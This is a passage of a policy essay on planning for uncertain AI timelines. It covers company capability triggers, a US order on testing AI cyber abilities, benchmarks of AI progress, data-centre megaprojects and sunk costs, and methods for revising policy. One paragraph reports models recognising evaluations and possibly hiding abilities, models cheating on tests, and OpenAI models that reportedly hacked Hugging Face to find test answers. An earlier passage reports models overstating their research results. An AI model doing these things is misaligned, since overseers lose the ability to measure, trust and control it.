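By 2024 three leading AI companies had published policies with capability triggers. OpenAI rated its models from low to critical in four areas of risk, and would not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards. Google DeepMind defined critical capability levels but chose safeguards case by case. Anthropic linked each capability level to a set of safeguards.

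### The trigger that Anthropic reached in May 2025

Anthropic's policy required safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether the model crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule out that the safeguards were necessary. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related test tasks, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before.

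The company used other AI models to screen conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It paid outsiders to report ways around these filters. To protect the weights from theft, it limited how quickly data could leave its systems and required two people to authorise sensitive actions.

Anthropic also reserved the option to switch the measures off if it found that a model was below the threshold. It has instead kept and strengthened them, without ever establishing whether the original model had reached the threshold. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that the company supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models come out before such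 studies finish.

Anthropic adopted the safeguards because of uncertainty while it finished its evaluation, and the same uncertainty now keeps them in place. Its July 2026 policy commits it to maintaining or improving them. Keeping them is still probably right, because later models are more capable than Opus 4.

### How Anthropic changed its commitments

Anthropic had begun to soften its triggers earlier. In October 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards. A model with that ability would now prompt more testing and faster preparation of those safeguards, because Anthropic had concluded that the abilities it first chose did not justify ASL-3. The company also extended the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, and says it did so after finishing one round three days late. In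 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats its security had to stop.

The February 2026 rewrite went much further. Anthropic had previously promised to keep the risks from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did, and to pause if necessary. It now separates the measures it plans to take alone from those it recommends for the whole industry. Many of its goals are now nonbinding public targets. In return, it publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

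Under Anthropic's July 2026 version, two situations still require a delay, and both involve a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

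The company argues that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it acknowledges in its policy that it may rarely know enough about its competitors to tell whether either situation applies.

"Highly capable" has also been hard to define. Anthropic revised the definition in April and again in July, and it concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Under the July text, steady progress does not meet the second test, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools.

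Karnofsky, who supported the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always revise its policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company has abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when that would be dangerous. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, but warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

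The episode counts against relying on a company's own trigger. Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and could rewrite its promise, which it did before reaching the levels that would have burdened it most. Governments can still learn from its experience, because few other organisations have published as much about which tests failed and why.

### Which models the June 2026 order covers

A US executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, creates a capability trigger but no compute threshold. It directs several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

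A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The process is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the process is, because the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models ten days later. OpenAI also released GPT-5.6 only to approved customers at first, after a government request.

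The agencies had until 1 August to set up the process. According to Spencer Fane, that deadline passed without any publicly confirmed framework, so outsiders cannot tell which models the order covers. Secrecy helps because developers cannot train a model to pass or fail a test they have not seen. But if officials moved the threshold, outsiders could not check whether they were responding to better models or to a company's complaints. The trigger is also narrow, because it would not cover a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

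### Measurements that could test a short timeline

These triggers respond to particular dangers. A government that based a policy on a short AI timeline would also need to know whether the timeline still looked accurate, and three kinds of measurement could help.

METR measures the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. It times human experts on each task, runs AI models on the same tasks, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds with a given reliability. By May 2026, the best result at 80% reliability was about three hours. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that task length at 50% reliability had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If the 80% figure doubles at the same rate, it will reach about 10 hours by May 2027. If it doubles every four months, it will reach about 25 hours. One year of data could therefore distinguish between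 these trends.

But METR's test can't measure a model's limit once the model completes nearly all the tasks, and adding tasks that take experts weeks to complete is slow and expensive. The existing tasks also have clear goals, and METR can score most of them automatically, which makes them easier than much real programming.

The benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to paid work. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their results are at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence against forecasts of slow progress on this kind of work.

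The index is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because a freelance project comes with a written brief and ends when the client gets the files, while an employee has to work out what needs doing and fit it to colleagues' work. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that none of six recent models met the research group's standard for its own employees on any task drawn from its work. The index will also become less useful to officials as scores approach 100%.

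Tests of AI doing AI research are most relevant to the shortest timelines, many of which assume that AI will speed up its own development. The results so far conflict. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts choose experiments for eight open-ended research tasks. The model used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. But in Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results.

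AI may be better at choosing experiments on a set problem than at finding a new approach, which would explain both results. Two newer models did better in Epoch's test, but they had already been exposed to the human method. This problem will recur because each published discovery can enter the next model's training data.

Models that recognise tests can distort all three measurements. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a test in which an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such a model could hide an ability, making its score too low. Models can also cheat, which makes their scores too high. Spencer Fane reports that the OpenAI models that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

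Published scores also lag behind the best models, because companies test and use models internally before releasing them. Governments have only limited ways to learn about these unreleased models. California collects summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. These disclosures cover risks, so governments may learn little from them about a model that is much better at ordinary work.

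### What a loosening trigger would need

Current rules contain a few ways to relax a safeguard for a single model. Under the AI Act, for example, a developer whose model the Commission has singled out by decision can, after six months, ask the Commission to reconsider if there are new reasons. But none of the triggers above would relax a policy because AI was progressing more slowly than the policy's drafters had expected.

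Loosening a rule is harder to justify with tests than tightening it. A single convincing demonstration can show that a model is dangerous, but a test that finds no danger may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. A trigger for loosening has to rely on an event not happening by the time a short timeline implied it would. How much officials should conclude from the event's absence depends on how likely that absence would have been under a short timeline.

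Suppose an official gives short timelines a 50% chance. The official thinks the best score on the Remote Labor Index has an 80% chance of passing 80% by the end of 2027 if timelines are short, and a 30% chance if they are not. If the score stays below that level, the probability of short timelines falls to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 22%.

If a chip control helps only if the timeline is short, the official should then accept costs of up to 22% of that benefit, down from 50%. But if companies kept their best models out of the test, a low score would be quite likely even under a short timeline. If that likelihood were 50%, a low score would reduce the official's estimate of the probability of a short timeline only to about 42%, which would hardly justify changing the policy.

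A loosening trigger therefore requires tests of the strongest internal models, run by people who work hard to bring out the models' abilities. It should also use several measurements with different weaknesses, and the evaluator should have no stake in the result. Nvidia, for example, would gain from a finding that powerful AI was far off, while Anthropic would gain from a finding that it was near.

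How hard a mistake is to undo also matters. If a company relaxes a safeguard on a model it runs on its own computers, it can usually restore the safeguard within days. A government that allows chip sales to China cannot get the chips back, so it should demand stronger evidence before it loosens export controls.

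## Compute megaprojects and industrial policy justified by an AI race

Slower AI progress than expected would also weaken the case for some of the world's largest construction projects. Four American technology companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, largely on data centres and the chips inside them. The federal government has contributed much less money, but it has provided land, sped up permits, subsidised chip factories and taken a 9.9% stake in Intel. Officials have often defended this help as a way to stay ahead of China in AI. If very capable AI takes longer to arrive, builders and governments will have to decide which unfinished projects to complete. They should ignore money already spent, but experiments suggest that it often influences such decisions.

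### Private and public commitments

The best-known private project is Stargate, a company that intends to build $500 billion of data centres for OpenAI over four years. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) lists SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX as the initial investors, and says the project will "secure American leadership in AI" and provide a strategic capability for national security. The goal was 10 gigawatts by 2029, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. OpenAI's *Stargate Community* (2026) reports that OpenAI was more than halfway there in planned capacity by January 2026, and Developments Today's *OpenAI is framing compute as the central infrastructure problem* (2026) reports that it passed the goal later that year. Planned capacity includes sites still under construction, such as the one in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, where Oracle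 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies justify this spending to investors mainly by citing customer demand. Fitzgerald counted how often each company mentioned superintelligence when reporting its results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Google.

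Race arguments are more prominent in public policy. In July 2025 President Trump ordered faster environmental reviews for large data centres and told agencies to offer federal land for them. The White House published its AI plan, titled *Winning the Race*, the same day. The CHIPS Act, which set aside $39 billion for chip factories, passed in August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Its supporters mostly cited the pandemic chip shortage and American dependence on Taiwan, and officials added AI to the case later.

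The most explicit race proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In November 2024 it called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence, with multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies (The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, and the commission also wanted the Pentagon to give AI projects its highest priority rating for resources. It did not propose an investment plan, and Congress does not appear to have created the programme. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) preferred the Apollo programme as a model because it drew on the whole of society, but they agreed that American leadership in AI was vital.

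| Commitment | Source of support | Size | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending by four technology companies | Private | $720–740 billion in 2026 | Customer demand |
| Stargate | Private | $500 billion intended over four years | American leadership, security and jobs |
| Federal land and faster permits | Public, mostly in kind | No single figure | Winning the AI race |
| CHIPS Act factory grants | Public | $39 billion | Secure chip supply; later also AI |
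| Intel stake | Public | $8.9 billion, from grants already awarded | Chip supply and dominance in AI |
| AI "Manhattan Project" | Public, proposed only | No budget | Reaching general AI before China |

The factory grants, spread over several years, equal about 5% of what the four companies expect to spend in 2026. The federal government could therefore withdraw its money without stopping most of the construction. It has more influence over construction through its control of land, permits and electricity rules.

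### What is hard to reverse

SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will build and own a data center campus for OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio, partly on land that the Energy Department controls at a former uranium enrichment plant. OpenAI has signed a 20-year lease for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, reports that SB Energy also plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines. The first 800 megawatts, about a tenth of the campus, should be ready in 2028, and construction should last until 2032. Most of the campus would therefore come too late for someone who expected decisive AI by 2028.

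The power plant and lines could serve other customers if enough of them wanted electricity in southern Ohio. A data-centre building is more specialised, because it needs heavy cooling and far more power than a warehouse, but another computing company could use it. Chips are easy to move but lose value quickly. Google told investors that about 65% of its recent technical investment went on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. The rest went on data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years.

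If a company writes off a server evenly over six years, its accounts value the server at 67% of its original price after two years, but the market value can fall faster. Nvidia's B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100, which is two years older. If the B200 cost the same as the H100 did new and buyers cared only about speed, the H100 would be worth at most 1/2.3, or 43%, of its original price. A shortage can hold the price up, while a slump in AI would push it down just when owners wanted to sell.

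Long contracts also make stopping expensive, because many require a minimum payment even if the buyer takes nothing. By September 2026 Google had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capital spending for the year. It had another $152 billion in obligations such as leases that had not yet begun. Google might resell or renegotiate some of these commitments, but a general slowdown in AI would leave few buyers.

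Debt also adds fixed payments, which lenders expect even if AI disappoints. Over the year to September, the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70% to $62 billion, giving them more reason to raise money from outside. Meta was selling $35 billion of stock in October, according to Second Order by TKN's *Hyperscalers Stack*. Unlike lenders, shareholders are not owed repayment and can lose their money if AI disappoints.

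Jobs build local support for a project, mostly during construction. OpenAI expects the Ohio project to create 35,000 construction jobs but only 2,500 permanent ones. Politicians would therefore face the most pressure to continue the project when it was half built, which is also when stopping it could save the most money.

### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 433.3 million Intel shares for $8.9 billion. The money came from $5.7 billion in unpaid CHIPS Act grants and $3.2 billion for a programme to make secure chips for the military. In Intel's announcement, Commerce Secretary Lutnick linked the investment to "reinforcing our country's dominance in artificial intelligence".

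Legally, the government could undo its investment in Intel more easily than almost any other commitment in this area, because it can sell the shares. But a large sale could depress the price, and investors might see it as a loss of official confidence. Intel's announcement sets no date or condition for selling the shares. It describes a warrant that would let the government buy another 5% of the company at $20 a share if Intel stopped owning at least 51% of its chip-manufacturing business. This discourages Intel from selling the factories, even if selling them later made more sense.

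Intel had already received $2.2 billion under terms that let the government reclaim money or share in profits. The deal cancelled those terms "to create permanency of capital", which gave Intel more certainty but left the government with less power to respond if the company failed to deliver.

Ownership also creates a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department, which negotiated the stake, also runs BIS, whose export rules affect Intel and its competitors. The government has limited control over the company because it has no board seat and has agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, but it still benefits from a higher share price. Court documents described in TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) suggest that a Commerce lawyer encouraged Intel's directors to consider how a friend in the administration could help, including with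 customers, and warned that a refusal "will have consequences". Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the arrangement.

The government's Intel shares fell in value from about $61 billion on 22 June 2026 to about $24 billion on 6 November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). They were still worth 2.75 times what the government had paid. That profit so far is poor evidence of whether the policy is achieving its purpose. A better test would be whether Intel can make advanced chips that American companies want to buy.

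### When to finish a project

Deciding whether to finish a project requires three estimates: the future benefit of the finished project (V), the remaining cost (C), and what the owner could recover by stopping now (S). The owner should finish if

V > C + S.

S includes money from selling land and equipment, minus any cancellation fees. Past spending does not appear because the owner has lost it whether or not the project continues. Continuing because of that spending is the sunk-cost error.

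Suppose a government has spent $6 billion on a computing campus. Finishing it would cost another $8 billion, while stopping would recover $2 billion. The finished campus would be worth $7 billion commercially, plus $10 billion for security if decisive AI arrives soon enough for an early lead to matter. If the probability of that is p, the campus's expected value is 7 + 10p billion dollars, and the government should finish it if p is above 30%.

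Officials first put p at 50%, then lower it to 22% when AI progress disappoints, as in the earlier example of a test that could count against short timelines.

| Situation | Value if finished | Cost to finish plus recoverable value | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast, p = 50% | $12 billion | 8 + 2 = $10 billion | Finish |
| Delayed timeline, p = 22% | $9.2 billion | 8 + 2 = $10 billion | Stop |
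| Delayed timeline, only $3 billion of work left | $9.2 billion | 3 + 2 = $5 billion | Finish |
| Delayed timeline, $3 billion cancellation fee | $9.2 billion | 8 + 2 − 3 = $7 billion | Finish |

The delayed timeline reverses the decision whether the government has already spent $1 billion or $20 billion, but only if the news arrives while much of the work remains. Finishing a nearly complete project can be sensible even if starting it was a mistake, so a project's supporters have a reason to build quickly, before anyone can check the forecast.

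The cancellation fee changes the result without making the campus more useful. The fee is a real cost to the government as a buyer, but for the country as a whole, much of it may be a transfer to suppliers. Finishing the campus to avoid the fee could therefore waste labour and materials that others could use.

### Experiments on sunk costs

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 business students to play a company executive who allocates research money between two divisions. Some students made the first funding choice themselves, while others learned that a predecessor had made it. Staw then told them that the chosen division had done well or badly, and gave them another $20 million to divide. Students whose own choice had failed gave that division about $13 million on average. The other groups gave the previously chosen division between $8 million and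 $10 million.

Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested the effect of past spending more directly in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). In one scenario, a company had spent 90% of a $10 million research budget on an aircraft that radar could not easily detect when a competitor began selling a better one. About 85% of participants would have spent the last $1 million to finish. In another group, which read a version without the earlier spending, only 17% would have spent $1 million on such an aircraft. In a field experiment, Arkes and Blumer gave some buyers of theatre season tickets a surprise discount. Those who paid full price attended about 4.1 of the first five plays, compared with 3.3 for those who got a discount. The difference faded in the second half of the season.

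Later studies support a real but smaller and less general sunk-cost effect. The Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people in 36 groups, asked participants whether they would attend a football match in freezing weather. They were about 0.3 standard deviations more willing if they had paid for the ticket than if it was free. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, also found that people commit more to a failing course of action when they have invested more in it and when they made the original decision.

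Other studies give less support to the sunk-cost effect. Conlon and Garland (1993) pointed out that in scenarios like the aircraft one, a project with more money spent is also closer to completion. When they varied the two separately, completion had a strong effect and past spending had little. Ashraf, Berry and Shapiro (2010) sold a water purifier to households in Zambia at randomly varied prices and found no sign that people who had paid more used it more.

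An experiment on students with imaginary budgets is also weak evidence about governments. A minister who continues a failing project may understand the arithmetic but want to avoid admitting a mistake before an election. Staw's result still suggests that someone other than the project's original sponsor should estimate the cost of finishing and the value of stopping. DARPA, for example, cancelled the robot vehicle only after its main supporter had left.

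### Whether the capacity would pay off anyway

Defenders of the build-out reply that customers will want the computing power even if AI progress slows. In the example above, a commercial value of $10 billion or more would make the timeline irrelevant to the decision.

Demand in 2026 supports them. Amazon's cloud business reported that it had sold its capacity into 2028, according to Second Order by TKN. *AWS vs Azure vs Google Cloud* (Sean, 2026) reports that all three of the largest cloud companies were short of capacity in the third quarter. AMD's data-centre revenue rose 97% in a year to a record $8.5 billion, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026). Microsoft lowered its spending forecast by $5 billion in October, but this was because suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

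This evidence is strong for the next two years and much weaker for a 20-year lease. Some of the demand also depends on investors who expect rapid progress. OpenAI plans to pay for the Ohio campus with future revenue and new capital, which investors might stop providing if AI disappointed them. Investors can change their minds while sales are still rising. Intel's shares fell 60% between June and early November even though its data-centre revenue had grown 78% in the latest quarter.

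The reply also weakens the case for public support. If a data centre will make money whatever the timeline, its owner does not need a subsidy to build it. Governments could still have other reasons to help, such as wanting the computers to be in the United States. But a subsidy justified only by the race should be open to revision when the forecast changes.

### Local opposition and the November 2026 votes

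On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests. They passed 27 measures to restrict or oppose data centres and rejected 13 to help or support them (Bonatesta 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The measures that passed included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums in Maine. In the remaining contest, voters in Harwood, North Dakota, rejected a review requirement.

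Ohio had 21 of the measures. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that voters in Ohio and elsewhere worried about water, electricity, noise and land. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Places that hold such votes may be unusually hostile to data centres, but a national Gallup survey cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* also found that 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area.

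These votes were mostly about local burdens, which residents bear whether very capable AI arrives in 2028 or 2050. Opposition can therefore restrain the build-out, but it does not test whether the forecast is right. Opponents, like legislators revising a forecast, also have much more influence before construction starts. Texas has $89.5 billion of data centres under construction, and Industrial Info Resources' *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion* predicts that a new moratorium on approvals there will have little effect on them.

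### Who pays if a project stops

A stranded cost is the part of an investment that its owner can no longer recover because the expected customers have gone. If a utility builds a power plant for a data centre that never opens, regulators may let it charge households for the plant. The Energy Department has published a projection that data centres will use between 6.7% and 12% of American electricity in 2028. If a utility built for the high figure and demand matched the low one, it would have almost twice the capacity its data centres needed.

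Regulators can move this risk to the builder. In July 2025, Ohio's utilities commission required new data centres above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's area to pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they request, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. The rule also includes an exit fee and requires companies to prove they can pay. In November, voters in Perry, Ohio, applied a similar idea to tax incentives by requiring developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees.

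Companies have also made voluntary promises. Microsoft said in January 2026 that it would ask for electricity rates that cover the full cost of new power plants and grid upgrades (The Energy Mag, *OpenAI Joins Microsoft in Pledging Data Centers Will Not Shift Energy Costs*, 2026). OpenAI's November pledge covers future campuses that it "owns and operates" (EconoTimes, *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses*, 2026). That wording would exclude a leased campus like the one in Ohio, although SB Energy has separately promised to pay for the grid upgrades there. A regulator's rule is safer for households than either company's promise because the company cannot withdraw it.

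Private companies bear most of the construction risk at the Ohio campus. OpenAI starts paying only when finished capacity is available. If it abandons the lease and SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia will reportedly cover a loss of up to $105 billion. But Nvidia earns most of its money from AI chips, so a collapse in AI demand would weaken Nvidia just when SB Energy needed the guarantee. Cash or a guarantee from a company outside the AI industry would give better protection.

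Staged funding reduces the amount at risk. *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) explains that Nvidia's restructured guarantee covers an initial phase of 4.25 gigawatts, about half the Ohio campus. The order of spending also affects how much is at risk. *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses that face votes* (Sean, 2026) reports that SpaceX plans to pay first for land and grid work at campuses in Arizona and Texas, which would cost more than $74 billion in total and still face public votes on 9 December. Other companies could use the land and grid connections if SpaceX stopped early. Ordering chips last also postpones the largest and fastest-ageing part of the cost.

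Governments can stage their support in the same way. The Commerce Department originally paid CHIPS Act grants as companies reached construction and production milestones, and Intel had received only about a fifth of its award by March 2025. The share deal released the rest at once. The commission's proposed multiyear contracts would weaken another check, the yearly budget decisions that helped to shrink the Strategic Computing Initiative. Companies reasonably want more certainty than a yearly vote provides, and a government could offer it by funding each stage in full but committing to the next only after a review of demand and the AI timeline. Construction milestones alone would not be enough, because a builder can meet them all on schedule even when the project is no longer justified.

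## Methods for planning a policy's revision in advance

Officials who fund a project in stages still have to decide what each review will examine and what should happen as a result. Three planning methods help with this. US air-quality regulators use planned adaptation, which combines scheduled reviews with research to inform them. The US Army has used Assumption-Based Planning, which lists the assumptions behind a plan and the events that would show they are failing. The Dutch flood-defence programme uses adaptive pathways, which map when to switch from one strategy to another. The evidence that these methods change decisions is good for air quality, mixed for the Dutch programme and thin for the Army. Together, the methods suggest what a revision clause for a chip control should contain.

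### Planned adaptation: the five-yearly review of air-quality standards

Presidents Carter, Reagan, George H. W. Bush and Clinton all ordered federal agencies to review their existing rules, with little visible result. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) examined 32 federal initiatives to find programmes that had done better. For each, they checked whether the government had committed in advance to re-evaluate the policy from scratch, and whether it had made a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that re-evaluation.

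Only five initiatives met both conditions. Six of the others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and McCray and colleagues could not confirm that any agency had kept them. Some agencies changed rules without gathering evidence. The highway safety agency studied the effects of its rules, but its staff knew of no rule it had adjusted as a result.

The most developed of the five is the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) programme for six common air pollutants. In 1977 Congress required the agency to review its limit for each pollutant every five years. A review has three stages:

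1. The agency's research staff summarise the evidence on the pollutant's health effects.
2. A committee of outside scientists, separate from the office that runs the air programme, checks the summary.
3. Policy officials decide whether to recommend a new limit to the head of the agency.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after opponents sued and courts ordered it to proceed. But it has reviewed all six pollutants and tightened or relaxed many of the limits. By 2010 it had changed its standard for airborne particles three times. It first regulated visible smoke, then particles under 10 micrometres, then those under 2.5, because studies found that smaller particles did the most harm.

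The reviews also gave people a reason to do the research. Congress gave the EPA more money for particle studies than the agency had requested, and scientists planned a ten-year programme around the coming reviews. McCray and colleagues argue that few people will pay to study a decision that everyone regards as permanent.

They cannot show that the EPA would have changed its limits more slowly without the reviews. Still, the programme is good evidence that a scheduled review can lead to both stricter and looser rules. In all five programmes, the people who assessed the evidence were separate from those who decided what to do about it. Outsiders usually had to impose planned revision, because agencies have reasons to dislike it. A rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, reversing a rule can make an agency look weak, and reviewing old rules uses money that officials want for new ones.

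### Assumption-Based Planning: the US Army's long-range plans

RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, developed Assumption-Based Planning after it began helping the Army plan 30 years ahead in 1987. The Army had been extrapolating from current trends, which works badly when the world changes abruptly. Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, describe five steps:

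1. List the assumptions whose failure would significantly change the plan.
2. Identify plausible events that could make each assumption fail within the planning period.
3. Define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly indicate that an assumption is becoming more or less likely to fail.
4. Choose actions that could prevent the failure, or bring it about if the planners would welcome it.
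5. Choose actions that would prepare the organisation for the failure if it happens anyway.

A signpost should be unambiguous and hard to fake. The Army, for example, assumed that the United States would remain the world's main peacekeeper. One intervention by the United Nations instead would not clearly disprove that assumption, and even seven might not. A single AI benchmark score is similarly ambiguous as a signpost.

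The method also helps planners decide when to act. They ask whether they will have enough warning of a failing assumption to respond effectively. If so, they can wait, but otherwise they should consider acting now.

In 1995 an Army general asked RAND to test Force XXI, the Army's concept for operations in the early 21st century. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, found that the concept's greatest weakness was missions other than war. They acknowledge that the Army already knew this and report no decision that changed because of their work, but they say that assumption-based planning had become the basis of a redesigned Army planning system.

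Such adoption is weak evidence, particularly because RAND invented the method and the Army paid for both studies. The 1993 report concedes that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works, and proposes the more modest test of whether planners find the method useful.

### Adaptive pathways: Dutch flood defence

Dutch planners have to work with sea-level forecasts about as uncertain as an AI timeline. By 2300 the sea could rise by about 1 metre in the lowest scenario of the UN's climate panel, or by 2.3 to 5.4 metres in the highest. The government may waste a great deal of money if it builds for the highest figure, or run out of time to protect the country if it builds for the lowest.

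*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) sets out a method for planning such revisions. Planners draw several possible strategies on one map, like lines on a metro plan. Each line ends at a tipping point, where the strategy no longer meets its objective. The map also shows where the government could switch to another strategy, and which signposts officials should monitor to know when to switch.

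The Dutch Delta Programme, which coordinates flood protection and freshwater supply, introduced a version of this approach in 2011. *The practice of Adaptive Delta Management in the Netherlands* (de Jong, de Vries and Timmermans, 2021) compared the theory with practice, using policy documents and 14 interviews. It found that the programme's maps contained only the preferred strategy, without signposts or transfer points. Local bodies hardly used the maps, and mostly planned for an average rise in sea level instead of a range.

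The programme also reviews its strategies every six years, although in theory it should review them whenever important evidence arrives. De Jong and colleagues expect the fixed timetable to help in practice.

The latest review changed the official strategy. The Deltaprogramma web page on the review says bluntly that continuing on the present course is not an option. Deltaprogramma (2026) calls for more intensive measures, including reserving space along all large bodies of water for stronger dikes. Reserving the space keeps open the option of building the dikes without committing the country to do so.

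Carrying out a revised strategy is harder. The Dutch national audit office found in *Zorgen over zoetwater* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026) that nearly three quarters of the freshwater measures it examined from 2015 to 2021 ran late. The official who leads the programme now wants water spending to rise from about 1% of GDP to at least 2%, according to *Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026).

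The Delta Programme sensibly gives the job of watching the evidence to its *Signal Group*, which includes experts from bodies such as the national weather institute and the statistics office. The ministry responsible for water attends only as an observer. Arthur Petersen, who co-wrote the study of planned adaptation, chairs the group.

### Proposals for AI rules since 2025

Several writers want AI export controls that officials can adjust more easily. Triolo, in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework*, points out that the October 2022 rules treated chips made with 16- or 14-nanometre technology as advanced, although leading manufacturers had already reached 7 and 5 nanometres. He proposes regular updates to the limits, a standing technical advisory process and a sliding scale that would let China buy better chips as the best American ones improved.

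One sliding scale would set the limit at a fixed share of the leading chip's total processing performance (TPP). The H200 rule's limit of 21,000 is about 58% of the B200's TPP. If the leading chip of 2028 reached 187,000, as in the earlier projection, the limit would rise to about 109,000, roughly three times the B200's TPP. This would preserve the relative American lead but let China's total computing power grow quickly. It would also adjust the limit without addressing whether the control is still worth having.

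Hoefer (2025), in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul*, prefers tiers based on risk and intended use, which the United States would develop with its allies. ICLE also wants flexible controls. But these proposals mostly leave open what evidence should prompt a change to a limit.

For AI laws in general, Frazier's *Good Policymaking in the Age of AI* recommends sunset clauses with stated criteria and independent evaluators, such as university law centres. It also suggests "sunrise" clauses, which prevent a law from taking effect until the regulator shows it can enforce it. Frazier admits that a vague sunset clause can leave companies unsure whether the law will last. Ordinary reviews have had mixed results. Nine US federal agencies analysed more than 1,300 regulations between 2001 and 2006 and changed very few, while a later study of 22 agencies found that 90% of reviews led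 to changes in the text, including clarifications.

### A revision clause for a chip control

Suppose that in December 2026 Congress bans sales to China of AI chips with a TPP of 21,000 or more. The clause below would specify when officials should loosen or tighten the ban. Its numbers are illustrative, and Congress would need technical advice to choose better ones.

| Element | Draft |
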